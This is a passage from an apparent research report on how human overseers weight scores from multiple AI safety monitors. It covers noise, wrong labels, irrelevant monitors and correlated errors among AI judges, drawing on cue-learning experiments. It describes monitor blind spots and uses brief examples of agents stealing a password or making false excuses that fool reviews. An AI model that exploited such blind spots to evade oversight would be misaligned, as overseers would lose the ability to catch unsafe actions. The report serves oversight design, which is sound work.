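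Another way is to weight the monitors by rank alone. If the overseer ranks the three monitors in the second row correctly and gives them weights of 3, 2 and 1, the combined d' is 2.27, close to the best possible 2.29. For A, B and C, the same weights give 4.07, and the best possible is 4.11. This suggests that participants in the cue-learning experiments who got the order right but made the weights too similar had learned most of what they needed. Ranking is not enough for the set with eight weak monitors, however. Even if the overseer gave the good monitor twice the weight of each of the others, the combined d' would be 1.85, still below the 2.00 of the good monitor alone.

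People may also stop ranking evidence when they are in a hurry. In an experiment on diagnosis from ambiguous evidence, participants in practice weighted the evidence either equally or by rank, and the advantage of ranking shrank as time pressure increased.

Overseers also need less experience to benefit from unequal weights when the monitors differ more in reliability. Suppose an overseer already knows how each monitor scores safe tasks, which are plentiful, and estimates each monitor's d' from its average score on the unsafe tasks seen so far. If the true d' values are 2, 1 and 0.5, weights estimated from two unsafe tasks would beat equal weights on average. If they are 1, 0.9 and 0.8, the overseer would need about 100 unsafe tasks, or 5,000 tasks in total if 2% of tasks are unsafe. A real person would need more in both cases, because these figures are for an overseer who remembers every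 score and makes no arithmetic errors.

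## How noise degrades learning

The estimate that an overseer needs between two and about 100 unsafe tasks to beat equal weights assumed that the record of which tasks were unsafe was accurate and that every monitor carried some information. In practice, the monitors' scores and the record contain random errors, and some monitors may be useless. Many experiments have found that such noise harms learning, but the largest review of the subject found almost no effect.

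The noise has four sources, which call for different remedies.

| Source of noise | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable outcomes | Two tasks get identical scores from every monitor, but only one of them is unsafe | Better monitors |
| Low repeatability | A model-written review rates the same transcript 7 in one run and 3 in the next | Averaging several runs |
| Wrong labels | An investigator records a harmless task as unsafe | Checking the labels |
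| Irrelevant monitors | The dashboard for a coding agent includes a classifier for rude language | Removing the monitor |

Each of these sources of noise can produce a flag on a task that the record lists as safe, so an overseer may be unable to tell which one caused it. Missing feedback and lasting changes in a monitor are separate problems.

### Outcomes that the monitors cannot fully predict

If harm followed exactly from three monitors' scores, an ideal learner could work out the three weights and a baseline from four tasks. Once harm also depends on things that no monitor detects, any single task can mislead, and the learner has to average over many. For uncorrelated scores, the number of tasks needed to estimate the weights to within a given percentage is proportional to

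(1 − Re²)/Re²

where Re is the predictability of the outcome. A fall in Re² from 0.67 to 0.33 therefore makes learning take about four times as many tasks, even for someone who makes no mistakes.

Uhl (1966) tested people at both of these levels, and with perfectly predictable and random outcomes. According to Holzworth, participants had 360 trials to learn to predict a number from three cues. One cue was strongly related to the number, another was weakly related in the opposite direction, and the third was useless. Performance fell steadily as Re² fell, and Uhl concluded that anything short of perfect predictability seriously impedes this kind of learning.

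Some of that decline was inevitable, since achievement cannot exceed Re. But people's answers also depended less on the cues when the outcome was noisier, as validity matching predicts. They had enough evidence to do better, since with Re² at 0.33, an ideal learner's estimate of each weight would typically be off by only about 0.04 after 360 trials.

Uhl's participants varied their answers too much, like Brehmer and Lindberg's students, who made overly extreme predictions from weak cues. Uhl's participants narrowed the range of their answers as the noise increased, but not enough.

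Monitors A, B and C give an Re of 0.28 when one task in 1,000 is unsafe, so their Re² is 0.08. That value falls between those of Uhl's two noisiest conditions, though the comparison is loose because Uhl's participants predicted a number rather than a rare event.

People don't seem to gather more evidence when they need it. In a 1979 experiment by Brehmer, 18 high school students tested hypotheses about how a cue related to an outcome, and used the same amount of information whether the cue's validity was high or low. An overseer who made up their mind about every monitor after 20 flags would make the same mistake.

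People do notice noise to some extent. Mellers (1986) trained 71 students on single cues and found that they later gave more weight to cue values that had been followed by less variable outcomes. In an experiment by Norman (1977), the outcome was the average of two cues plus a random error. After each trial, 60 students named the two cues they thought mattered, but they did not have to work out how much weight each deserved. Neither the amount of noise nor the number of cues made much difference to how well they did within the range Norman tested.

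### Scores that vary from run to run

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that reviews the same transcript twice can give it different ratings. Repeatability is the correlation between the ratings from two runs on the same tasks.

Suppose a review would have a validity of 0.78 if its random variation could be removed, but its repeatability is only 0.5. Half of the variance in its ratings then comes from real differences between tasks and half from chance. A single rating correlates with the stable part at √0.5, or 0.71, and only the stable part is related to harm. The validity of a single rating is therefore

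0.78 × √0.5 = 0.55

Averaging several runs cancels out some of the random part. If r is the repeatability of one run, the repeatability of an average of n runs is

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Averaging four runs gives a reliability of 0.8, which raises the validity to 0.78 × √0.8, or about 0.70. Quadrupling the runs to sixteen would raise it only to 0.76. No number of runs can raise it above 0.78, because averaging doesn't remove mistakes that the monitor makes every time.

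The right weight for a monitor depends on how many of its runs the overseer sees. If a company measures a monitor's validity on averages of four runs but shows its overseers single runs, overseers who believe the published figure will trust the monitor too much. Low repeatability can even make a monitor less useful than one that would otherwise be weaker. For example, a second monitor that has a validity of 0.37 and always gives the same input the same score is better than a single run of the review once the review's repeatability falls below about 0.23.

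York, Doherty and Kamouri (1987), in *The influence of cue unreliability on judgment*, tested 42 students with two cues whose validities were 0.78 and 0.37. They added random errors to the cues and showed several readings of each cue on every trial. The more valid cue was also the more repeatable in one group and the less repeatable in another, while a control group saw the true values. Overall, the errors did not affect people's consistency or accuracy, but their effect depended on whether people received outcome feedback.

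This result is better than expected from the arithmetic for single readings, but the students had several readings and could see how much they varied. An overseer who gets one score per monitor can't see that variation. With only 42 people in three groups and wide differences between individuals, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. The students believed they gave more weight to the more repeatable cue, whether or not they did, so asking overseers whether they allow for a monitor's noise would not be a good way to find out whether they do.

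Noise can also arise when a person reads the cue. An overseer who skims a long review may form a different impression each time. Brehmer (1970) studied this kind of noise in four experiments with 74 students, who watched two cars and judged where they would meet. The students perceived the cars' speeds unreliably. Holzworth reports that Brehmer could predict their performance by treating this unreliability as a loss of validity, as if the speeds had been poorer cues. People coped with their own unreliable perception the same way they coped with unpredictable outcomes.

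Some monitors usually work well but occasionally fail completely, for example by scoring the wrong transcript. If 30% of a monitor's scores are unrelated to the task but have the same average and spread as the rest, its validity falls by 30%, from 0.78 to 0.55. A repeatability of 0.5 causes the same loss, but occasional failures have a better remedy, which is to discard outlying scores. If five runs give 8, 8, 7, 8 and 1, the overseer should probably leave the 1 out of the average.

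O'Connor, Doherty and Tweney (1989) found that people cope badly when a cue sometimes fails outright. Thirty students made predictions from two cues, with five readings of each cue on every trial. All the readings contained small random errors, and in one condition one of the cues also failed outright on 30% of trials. Achievement was lower in that condition, even though the outcome was more predictable. Overseers who see several runs of a monitor may therefore still need to be told how to treat a stray score.

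### Wrong labels

Overseers usually learn whether a task was unsafe from an investigator or another AI, and either can be wrong. Even a small error rate matters a great deal when unsafe tasks are rare.

Suppose 1,000 of a million tasks are unsafe and 1% of all labels are wrong. Investigators correctly label 990 of the unsafe tasks, but they also label 9,990 of the 999,000 safe ones as unsafe, so about 91% of the "unsafe" labels are false. The table shows what an overseer would conclude about monitors A, B and C from these labels, assuming labelling errors are unrelated to the monitors' signals.

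| | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hit rate | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| Apparent hit rate | 9% | 15% | 33% |
| A flag multiplies the odds by | 90 | 7 | 2 |
| A flag appears to multiply the odds by | 9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The apparent hit rates rank the monitors incorrectly. Most tasks labelled unsafe are safe, so a monitor seems to catch more of them if it raises more false alarms. An overseer who compared the monitors by how many "unsafe" tasks each had caught would choose C, the worst of the three. Dividing each apparent hit rate by the monitor's false-alarm rate corrects the ranking, but A's flags still seem only a tenth as strong as they are.

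More experience would not correct these rates, because they are what the labels would show in the long run. Checking the labels would, and only the "unsafe" ones need it. If a second investigator with the same error rate but unrelated mistakes rechecked those 10,980 tasks, the share of false labels among tasks marked unsafe would drop from 91% to about 9%, and A's apparent hit rate would rise to 82%. The same 1% error rate would do little damage in a training course where half of the tasks were unsafe, since A's apparent hit rate would be 89%.

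Connolly and Miklausich (1973) argued that people usually learn practical judgement from feedback that contains errors, while laboratory studies nearly always give them the right answer. They compared three levels of error in the feedback on two simple judgement tasks. People performed worse when the feedback contained more errors, mainly because they became less consistent. There was also some evidence that what they learned from accurate feedback was more stable. Holzworth's summary doesn't give the error rates or mention rare outcomes, which make wrong labels so damaging to an overseer.

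### Irrelevant monitors

Irrelevant monitors do harm even when the overseer gives them less weight than a good one. Suppose one monitor has a d' of 2 and three others have a d' of 0. If the overseer gives each useless monitor half the weight of the good one, the combined d' is

2/√(1 + 3 × 0.5²) = 1.51

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the overseer would catch 21% of unsafe tasks instead of 37%.

People give weight to useless cues. Holzworth describes a 1973 experiment in which Castellan gave 595 students a relevant cue and different numbers of irrelevant ones. The number of irrelevant cues affected performance, and this effect shrank over 400 trials but never disappeared. The harm was greatest when the relevant cue had moderate validity. In another experiment that year, B. A. Armelius and K. Armelius asked 42 students to reproduce the validities of cues they had learned. The students were generally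 close, but they greatly overestimated the useless cue's validity when the cues were uncorrelated.

A weak cue can also make a strong one harder to learn. Brehmer (1973) had 96 high school students learn two single-cue tasks at the same time, and the low-validity cue interfered with learning the better cue more than the better cue interfered with learning the low-validity one. This may partly explain why Dudycha and Naylor found that a second cue hurt performance when people already had a good one.

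Edgell and Hennessey (1980) tested whether irrelevant cues also make people neglect the base rate. They assigned 84 students to tasks with either one or three irrelevant cues, in which the more common outcome occurred 70% or 90% of the time. With more irrelevant cues, students made less use of a 70% base rate, but the extra cues had little or no effect at 90%. Usually more than 90% of tasks are safe, so useless monitors may not make overseers forget that most tasks are safe, though they could still distract overseers from the good monitors.

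*Global Cue Inconsistency Diminishes Learning of Cue Validity* (2016) describes an experiment that combined useless cues with unpredictable outcomes. In it, 107 students refereed a game in which two computer players put tokens into three boxes, and the player with more tokens in at least two boxes won the round. The students could open only one box before predicting the winner. For each student, one box indicated the winner correctly in 75%, 85%, 95% or 100% of rounds, and the other two were no better than chance.

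Students quickly learned to open the good box when it was right 95% or 100% of the time. At 85% and 75% they improved very little in 400 rounds, and separate analyses of those groups found no reliable change with practice. Yet 120 rounds would have been enough to identify the good box. In 40 openings, a box that is right 75% of the time will be right about 30 times, and a useless box has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing that well.

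The students earned course credit regardless of their score, so they lost nothing by trying other boxes. They also saw only one cue per round, while an overseer usually sees every monitor's signal. Their situation is closest to that of an overseer who has time to open only one monitor's full report per task. If the best monitor is right 75% or 85% of the time, that overseer may keep opening the others' reports for months.

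The inconsistency mentioned in the paper's title was a second manipulation. For about half of the students, the good box worked in reverse, so the player with fewer tokens in it tended to win. These students opened it less often, particularly when it was highly valid, but the evidence for this effect is weak because the data favoured including it in the statistical model by only 1.22 to 1. When students in either condition did open the good box, they tended to interpret it correctly. The experiment did not test what happens when cues disagree.

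### Why the largest review found almost no effect

Across the 259 environments in Karelaia and Hogarth's data, predictability correlated at −0.01 with G and 0.08 with Rs. So on average, people in noisy environments matched the best weights as closely as people in predictable ones, and followed their own weights almost as consistently.

One possible reason is that this comparison is between different studies. Suppose people in one study have a consistency (Rs) of 0.80 when Re is 0.9 and 0.70 when Re is 0.7. In a second study with an easier task, consistency is 0.90 when Re is 0.7 and 0.80 when Re is 0.5. Noise lowers consistency by 0.10 in both studies, but the correlation between Re and Rs across the four groups is zero.

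Experiments that vary the noise within one task avoid this problem, and they find an effect on consistency. Naylor and Schenck (1968) gave nine groups of ten students 200 trials with a predictability (Re) of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Students were more consistent when the task was more predictable, but they were no better at getting the proportions of the weights right. Brehmer (1978) also found that people's judgements were more repeatable when the task was more predictable. The experimental evidence therefore supports the review's result on weights but not its result on consistency.

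The field studies in the review agree with these experiments. Across 45 field environments, Re had a correlation of 0.52 with Rs and a non-significant 0.22 with G. Field tasks resemble an overseer's work more than most laboratory tasks do, but they differed from one another in many ways besides predictability, so something other than noise may have made people less consistent.

Researchers' measure of learning, G, could also hide damage to the weights. With two uncorrelated cues, a person who gives a useless cue the same weight as a good one still has a G of 0.71. People can even get a high G without learning anything if they correctly assume from the start that higher cue values mean higher outcomes. Alm and Brehmer (1982) found signs of this in 48 students, who behaved much the same when outcomes were random as when the cue had a validity of 0.40. Alm and Brehmer suggested that people may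 not really learn in tasks with such weak cues, and may only show a strong tendency to expect a straight-line relationship.

For studies with several blocks of trials, Karelaia and Hogarth used only the last block, so their results show how well people performed at the end but not how long they took to learn. Noise could slow learning considerably without affecting those results. An overseer who has seen only a handful of unsafe tasks is still in the early stage of learning, which the last block doesn't cover.

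Averaging over people is a less convincing explanation. The review had one average per environment, which hides differences between individuals. But if noise stopped one person in five from learning anything, reducing their G from 0.90 to 0, the group's average would fall to 0.72. An effect that large should have shown up across so many environments.

The results fit together best if noise mainly makes people less consistent when they have a few cues that are all somewhat useful, but makes them weight the cues less accurately when they must first find out which ones are useful. Overseers with a crowded dashboard are in the second situation.

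### Looking for rules in random errors

Kuylenstierna and Brehmer (1981) proposed that noise makes people inconsistent because they look for rules to explain it. They gave 32 high school students a task with one cue, in which the best rule was a straight line. Some students had memory aids or instructions about the statistical nature of the task. Both helped somewhat, but the students still did not realise that a straight line was the best they could do, and they tried more complicated rules to account for the random variation in the outcomes. Kuylenstierna and Brehmer saw this as belief in the "law of small numbers", the mistaken idea that even a few cases will closely reflect the underlying pattern.

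An overseer could easily mistake noise for a pattern in a monitor's errors. Suppose 70% of a monitor's flags are correct on every type of task, and the overseer sorts 40 flags into eight types, with five flags in each. The chance that most of the flags in a given type are false is 16%, so the chance that this happens in at least one type is 76%. An overseer who then ignored the monitor on that type of task would wrongly dismiss 70% of its future flags there.

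Careful reasoning may make this worse. In a 1973 dissertation, Earle encouraged some participants to answer quickly from their first impressions, and others to reason slowly with paper and pencil. The careful group did better when the outcome was perfectly predictable, but the intuitive group did better when Re was slightly lower, at 0.95. The result may not apply to ordinary monitors, because the task had a single useful cue with a curved relationship to the outcome. Still, it suggests that asking overseers to explain every surprising outcome could encourage them to invent rules.

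Warning people about randomness has not reliably helped them learn. Brehmer and Kuylenstierna (1978) ran four experiments with 132 students. Telling the students that the task was probabilistic did not lead them to adopt statistical strategies, and telling them to use such strategies did not improve their performance. Brehmer and Kuylenstierna concluded that people lack the mental capacity to carry out these strategies unaided. If so, an overseer may need software that keeps count of how each monitor performs.

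### How errors draw attention to useless cues

Another explanation is that noise changes which cues people attend to. People generally pay more attention to predictive cues as they gain experience (Kruschke and Johansen, 1999). But when even the best cue is sometimes wrong, people use it less and turn to cues that predict nothing, according to *Global Cue Inconsistency Diminishes Learning of Cue Validity*.

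An experiment by Little and Lewandowsky (2009) supports this account. Participants sorted objects with four features into categories. A combination of two features determined the correct category, while the other two were related to each other but did not predict the category. Feedback followed this rule every time for some participants and only 75% of the time for others. The group with noisier feedback relied less on the two useful features. However, when participants later had to fill in missing features, this group did better than the other, whose answers were close to chance, apparently because it had attended to the features that did not matter for the category.

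That experiment measured attention indirectly, through a memory test. McColeman, Ancell and Blair (2011) used eye tracking, a more direct measure, and also found that people looked at irrelevant cues more often when the feedback was less reliable.

Castellan and Edgell (1973) proposed that on each trial a person first picks a cue and then picks an answer based on it. They tested this model on 512 students, who kept using both available cues even when one had no validity. If an overseer relies on a monitor that is right 75% of the time for four out of five judgements, and on a useless one that is right half the time for the fifth, overall accuracy is 70%. This is five percentage points lower than with the better monitor alone, and it can happen even if the overseer knows which monitor is better.

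## Monitors that make the same mistakes

The ideal weights given earlier assume that monitors err independently, but monitors that read the same transcript or run on the same language model often make correlated errors. Psychologists call correlation between cues "redundancy" because the second cue partly repeats the first.

Good monitors' scores also correlate because both monitors are usually right. Suppose two monitors each have a d' of 2 and their errors are independent. Their scores correlate at 0.50 if half of all tasks are unsafe, and at 0.07 if 2% are. Neither figure is a reason to trust them less. To find shared errors, a researcher has to look at only safe tasks or only unsafe tasks. Within either group the truth doesn't vary, so any remaining correlation comes from errors the monitors share.

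Shared errors are most dangerous when monitors miss the same unsafe tasks. Suppose two model-written reviews run on the same language model, and the same false excuses from an agent tend to mislead both. Each has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If their errors were independent, both would stay silent on 4% of unsafe tasks and 81% of safe ones, so two silences would divide the odds of an unsafe task by about 20. But if the second review misses 80% of the unsafe tasks that the first one misses, both stay silent on 16% of unsafe tasks. Two silences then divide the odds by only about 5, compared with 4.5 for a single silence, so the overseer should discount the second silence. If the false alarms are still independent, two flags multiply the odds by 76, and the overseer should still treat the second flag as strong evidence.

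### How often AI judges err together

Most measurements of shared errors come from AI judges, which grade answers instead of watching agents. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine judges on a panel were wrong on 5.1% of about 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, they are worth about

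k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges, which is 2.2 for this panel. The formula also sets a ceiling of 1/r, so adding more judges of the same kind could never make the panel worth more than 2.6 independent ones.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, even when those came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were accurate models, or if they shared a developer or a base architecture. A company that buys its second monitor from another developer can therefore expect fewer shared errors, but it should still expect many if both monitors are very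 accurate.

Using a different type of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. Both kinds may have applied the grading criteria too literally or picked up the same habits in training, but the data were not enough to tell which. None of this work tested activation probes, which read a model's internal states instead of text and so may fail on different tasks.

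### What correlation does to the best weights

Take two monitors that return scores, each rescaled so that safe tasks average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If their errors correlate at r among both safe and unsafe tasks, the best weights are proportional to

d'₁ − r × d'₂ for the first monitor

d'₂ − r × d'₁ for the second

and the best possible combination has

combined d' = √((d'₁² + d'₂² − 2 × r × d'₁ × d'₂) / (1 − r²))

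Two monitors that each have a d' of 1.5 have a combined d' of 2.12 if their errors are independent. If their errors correlate at 0.8, the combined d' is only 1.58, so the second monitor adds only 0.08. A monitor with a d' of 0.5 would add as much if its errors were independent of the first monitor's.

When the monitors are unequal, correlation also changes their relative weights. The next table shows this for monitors with d' values of 2 and 1.

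| Correlation of errors | Best weights (better : weaker) | Combined d', best weights | Combined d', equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 : 1 | 2.24 | 2.12 |
| 0.2 | 3 : 1 | 2.09 | 1.94 |
| 0.5 | 1 : 0 | 2.00 | 1.73 |
| 0.8 | 2 : −1 | 2.24 | 1.58 |

When the monitors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the weaker monitor is zero, even though it would be useful on its own. At 0.8 its best weight is negative, and with that weight the pair performs as well as it would if the errors were independent. Equal weights at 0.8 give 1.58, compared with 2.00 for the better monitor alone.

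A weaker monitor can deserve a negative weight even if it usually gives unsafe tasks higher scores, because its score can reveal the better monitor's errors. Suppose long transcripts raise both monitors' scores, whether or not the agent did anything wrong. The better monitor gives a task a 2, its average for unsafe tasks, which on its own would multiply the odds that the task is unsafe by about 7. If the weaker monitor gives the task a 0, length probably did not inflate the better monitor's score, and the two scores together multiply the odds by about 65. If the weaker monitor gives it a 2, which is high even for an unsafe task, the transcript is probably just long, and the two scores together multiply the odds by only 2.3.

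Even a monitor with a d' of 0 can help in this way. Psychologists call such a cue a suppressor. Transcript length, for example, might not predict safety by itself, but if it correlated at 0.8 with the errors of a monitor whose d' is 2, subtracting the right multiple of it from the monitor's score would raise d' to 3.33. Removing irrelevant monitors is therefore good advice only when their noise is unrelated to the useful monitors' errors.

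Negative weights are risky if the overseer has misjudged the correlation. An overseer who used weights of 2 and −1 when the real correlation was 0.5 would get a d' of 1.73, less than the better monitor alone provides. An overseer who suspects heavy overlap but has not measured it would be safer ignoring the weaker monitor. Safe tasks are plentiful, so a company can measure the correlation of false alarms fairly easily, but shared misses are harder to measure because they only occur on unsafe tasks.

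### Why the experiments disagree

Since the 1960s, psychologists have used laboratory tasks unrelated to AI to test how people handle redundant cues, and their results seem to conflict. They describe redundancy by the overall correlation between cues, which includes any correlation that arises because the cues predict the same outcome.

In their 1968 experiment on predictability, Naylor and Schenck also set the correlation between the two cues at 0, 0.4 or 0.8. According to Holzworth, people predicted the outcome more accurately when the cues were more strongly correlated, especially when the outcome was highly predictable. Their predictions were also more consistent.

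This result may not show that redundancy helps, because Naylor and Schenck used the same three levels of predictability (Re) whatever the correlation. To keep Re at 0.9 as the correlation between two equally valid cues rises from 0 to 0.8, each cue's validity has to rise from 0.64 to 0.85. People with redundant cues could then do well with either cue alone. If validity is held constant instead, predictability falls as the correlation rises. Two cues with validities of 0.6 give an Re of 0.85 when they are uncorrelated, but only 0.63 when they correlate at 0.8. Dudycha, Dudycha and Schmitt pointed out in 1974 that many experiments had confused redundancy with other features of the task in this way. This may be why two similar experiments with 50 trials reached opposite conclusions. In the 1971 experiment, people learned fastest when the two cues had a high positive correlation, but in the 1974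 experiment, they did better when redundancy was lower.

Schmitt's 1973 dissertation avoided the problem by using unequal cues, with validities of 0.80 and 0.60. Together, the cues explain about 90% of the variation in the outcome whether they correlate at 0.12 or 0.95, but the best weights change from about 0.74 and 0.51 to 2.36 and −1.64. At the higher correlation, people were more consistent, but they could not match the best weights and their achievement was lower. Schmitt and Dudycha (1975) reported that people in the published experiments tended to weight the cues equally. Perfectly consistent equal weights would give an achievement of 0.94 at the lower correlation and 0.71 at the higher one, where the better cue alone would give 0.80.

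Miller and Sarafino (1970) studied how people weighted five cues with validities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The cues were uncorrelated for one group, while for the other the three weakest correlated with one another at 0.75. The second group judged less accurately and gave too much weight to the weak, redundant cues. They apparently weighted every cue by its validity, as if the cues were uncorrelated. With exactly these correlations, the best weights for the three weakest cues would be about 0.52, 0.12 and −0.28.

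Brehmer tested the same idea in 1971 with 40 students, in an experiment on how learning transfers from one task to another, and the results did not support it. Armelius and Armelius tested it in 1974 with 64 students, using a suppressor cue, and found that people's weights did follow the cues' simple validities. A larger experiment by Brehmer in 1974 suggests a possible explanation. Pairs of students learned the best weights for correlated cues when the outcome was highly predictable, but showed no sign of learning them when it was less predictable. When monitors watch for rare unsafe tasks, the outcome is hard to predict, so overseers are more likely to resemble the students who did not learn the best weights.

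Karelaia and Hogarth compared results across studies rather than varying redundancy within one. G averaged 0.89 with no redundancy, 0.78 with some and 0.76 with high redundancy. Part of this drop was due to the number of cues, since tasks with more cues also tended to have more redundant ones. After they controlled for predictability and the number of cues, redundancy was still associated with a lower G, but not with lower achievement or consistency.

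An earlier example, in which correlation raised the G of people with wrong weights, is consistent with this because the best weights stayed the same as the correlation rose. If the cues' validities stay the same instead, the best weights move apart and can turn negative, and people who weight cues equally or by validity fall further behind.

The same data also suggest that practice matters more when cues are redundant. The next table shows G × Rs, the share of the possible achievement that people reached (ignoring C).

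| Redundancy | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Some | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| High | 0.46 | 0.83 |

The large difference in the last row comes from only 13 environments without learning and 12 with it. These involved different people doing different tasks, so the difference does not measure improvement. When Karelaia and Hogarth analysed improvement between the first and last blocks of trials, redundancy predicted larger gains in achievement in only one of their three statistical models. The table gives reason to expect that overseers with overlapping monitors will start badly, but it is only weak evidence that they will catch up.

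### Seeing the overlap without using it

The experiments suggest that noticing an overlap between two monitors is easier than adjusting the weights given to them. In the 1973 experiment by Armelius and Armelius in which people overestimated a useless cue, the 42 students also reproduced the correlation between the cues, and they came close to the true figure when the cues were redundant. Armelius and Armelius concluded that people did poorly on suppressor tasks because they could not adjust their weights, not because they had failed to learn the correlations.

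In a later experiment, 82 students underestimated the correlation between cues by about half, but they could still tell stronger correlations from weaker ones. How well they detected the correlation was unrelated to how well they predicted the outcome. An overseer may likewise know that two monitors nearly always agree and still count them as two pieces of evidence.

After 100 trials with a suppressor cue, 10 of 24 students did better than they could have by using the validities alone. Knowing what the cues mean may also help. Muchinsky and Dudycha (1974) had 200 students predict a numerical outcome either from cues with abstract labels or from a loan applicant's monthly debt and number of creditors. Students used the suppressor only when the cues had meaningful labels, and then only in the less predictable task. Telling overseers that a monitor overreacts to long transcripts might therefore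 help them more than giving them a correlation of 0.8.

### Taking agreement as proof

Correlation neglect is the failure to allow for overlap between sources. Suppose half of all tasks are unsafe, and three monitors each put the chance that a particular task is unsafe at 70%. If the monitors are independent, the overseer should multiply their likelihood ratios and conclude that the chance is 93%. If they are effectively copies of one another, the chance is still 70%, which is also what the overseer would get by averaging. *To Bayes or Not to Bayes* contrasts averaging with a "naïve" use of Bayes' rule, which assumes independence, as models of how people combine forecasts from two or three advisors. Real monitors are usually neither fully independent nor exact copies, so neither method is right for all of them.

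Budescu and Yu (2007), in *Aggregation of Opinions Based on Correlated Cues and Advisors*, varied the validity of the cues and the correlation between them in three studies. Their model predicted that people's confidence would depend on the correlation, but confidence depended instead on how predictable the event seemed, how much the advisors agreed and how confident the advisors said they were. Correlated advisors agree more often, so people who rely on agreement can become more confident when that agreement is weaker evidence.

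In a comment on Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world*, a researcher reports a similar result from a study of opinions, in which people gave too much weight to agreement between related sources and too little to conflicting independent opinions. The participants had no reason to suspect that the sources were related, so their mistake was partly due to a lack of information. The company can give overseers this information by telling them which monitors share a model or training data.

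Feedback may also help. In a small 1975 experiment by Armelius and Armelius, the outcome was less predictable when the two cues were more redundant, so the 20 students should have been less confident when redundancy was higher. Without feedback, they were more confident. Feedback reduced this effect. Armelius and Armelius found no effect of redundancy on confidence in another experiment that year, with 100 students, but they suspected that their five-point scale was too crude to detect one.

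The most recent experiment, *More Isn't Always Better*, used AI advisors. Tsuchiya and Baba recruited 348 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, would reoffend or would want a second date. They made a prediction, read the advice of one, three or five AIs, then gave a final answer. Each AI was a decision tree (a simple model that applies a series of tests to each case) and was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases. All the trees for a task came from the same 500 training cases, which makes shared errors likely.

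Before seeing any advice, people were right 64% of the time. On the income task, average accuracy was 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, the median rose from 64% to 68%. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on either task, and the number of AIs made no significant difference to predictions of reoffending.

Agreement within the panel had a much larger effect. The table shows what people with three AIs did when their first answer differed from the majority's.

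| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the majority, AIs unanimous | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Switched to the majority, AIs split 2 to 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority, AIs unanimous | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority, AIs split 2 to 1 | 60% | 75% | 65% |

People also became more confident after unanimous advice and less confident after a split. When one of five AIs disagreed with the others, switching fell from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task, but did not change significantly on the income task. For 88 of the 348 participants, the three AIs had names, faces and a conversational style, but these participants relied on them no more than the others relied on plain AIs.

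Tsuchiya and Baba describe the response to unanimity as overreliance. People certainly lost many correct answers this way, but unanimous panels were usually right, and following them improved accuracy on two of the three tasks. If both answers were equally common, three independent AIs with 70% accuracy would be right 93% of the time when they all agreed, so switching to their answer would be sensible. The experiment shows that agreement sways people strongly. It does not show whether people would discount agreement between near-copies, because it did not vary how closely the AIs' errors were related.

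Several monitors built on one model would agree more often, including on tasks where they are all wrong. Overseers would then less often see one monitor disagree with the rest, which is what made these participants trust their own judgement. A dashboard could counter this by grouping such monitors and showing their combined score as one signal.

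## What feedback teaches, and what the overseer never sees

How much an overseer can learn about a set of monitors depends on what they find out after each decision. Outcome feedback tells people the truth about a case after they have judged it. In the database case, an investigator might report the next day that the agent really did steal the password. Cognitive feedback shows people their own weights. The company might show the overseer that, over the last 200 tasks, the reasoning monitor moved their judgement three times as much as the classifier did. Task information describes how the cues relate to the outcome. For example, the company might publish each monitor's hit and false-alarm rates.

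Psychologists have compared these kinds of feedback since the 1960s in laboratory tasks unrelated to AI. Many of the older experiments told people both how much weight they were giving each cue and how well each cue predicted the outcome, so those experiments can't show which information helped.

### Which feedback helps

In 1965, Todd and Hammond had 72 students estimate a number from the size of a circle, the position of a chord across it and the position of a pointer on its edge. According to Holzworth, students who could compare their own weights with the cues' validities learned more than students who saw the correct number after each estimate, and students who got both kinds of feedback did no better than those who got only the comparison. In another experiment that year, Newton had people predict school grades from four cues, and accuracy improved significantly in the three conditions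 that included the cues' validities. This suggests that the validities were the useful part of the feedback.

Hoffman, Earle and Slovic (1981) had 182 people predict a number from three cues of unequal importance. When the cues had curved relationships to the number, people did not learn those relationships from outcomes, even when they could choose which cases to see. They did learn from computer displays that showed the task's pattern beside their own. They also learned when they could adjust the cues themselves and hear a tone change pitch with the correct answer. An overseer's task should be easier, because a higher monitor score usually means more danger.

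Karelaia and Hogarth compared kinds of feedback across many studies. The table shows G × Rs, which ignores C and measures the share of possible achievement that people reached. Some studies gave more than one kind of feedback.

| Feedback | Environments | At the start | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Outcome feedback | 92 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Cognitive feedback | 25 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
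| Task information | 19 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

People with task information improved most, but they also started lowest and had the most room to improve. Karelaia and Hogarth found that task information added between 0.08 and 0.12 to the improvement after adjusting for starting level and other differences between the studies. Outcome feedback and cognitive feedback did not reliably add to it. Even task information did not reliably add to the improvement in achievement itself, so its advantage is modest.

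Li and Steyvers' participants could only have learned what an AI's confidence meant from outcomes, so it is odd that outcome feedback did no better than no feedback. The difference may be that they had only one signal to learn. Karelaia and Hogarth cite earlier work in which outcome feedback helped people in simple tasks, such as those with two cues, but not in complex and uncertain ones. Outcome feedback can also make people less consistent. In a study of 160 students by Schmitt, Coyle and Saari (1977), it slightly improved the students' weights but made them apply those weights less consistently. An overseer who adjusts the weights after every surprising result may have the same problem.

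### When the right weights do not help

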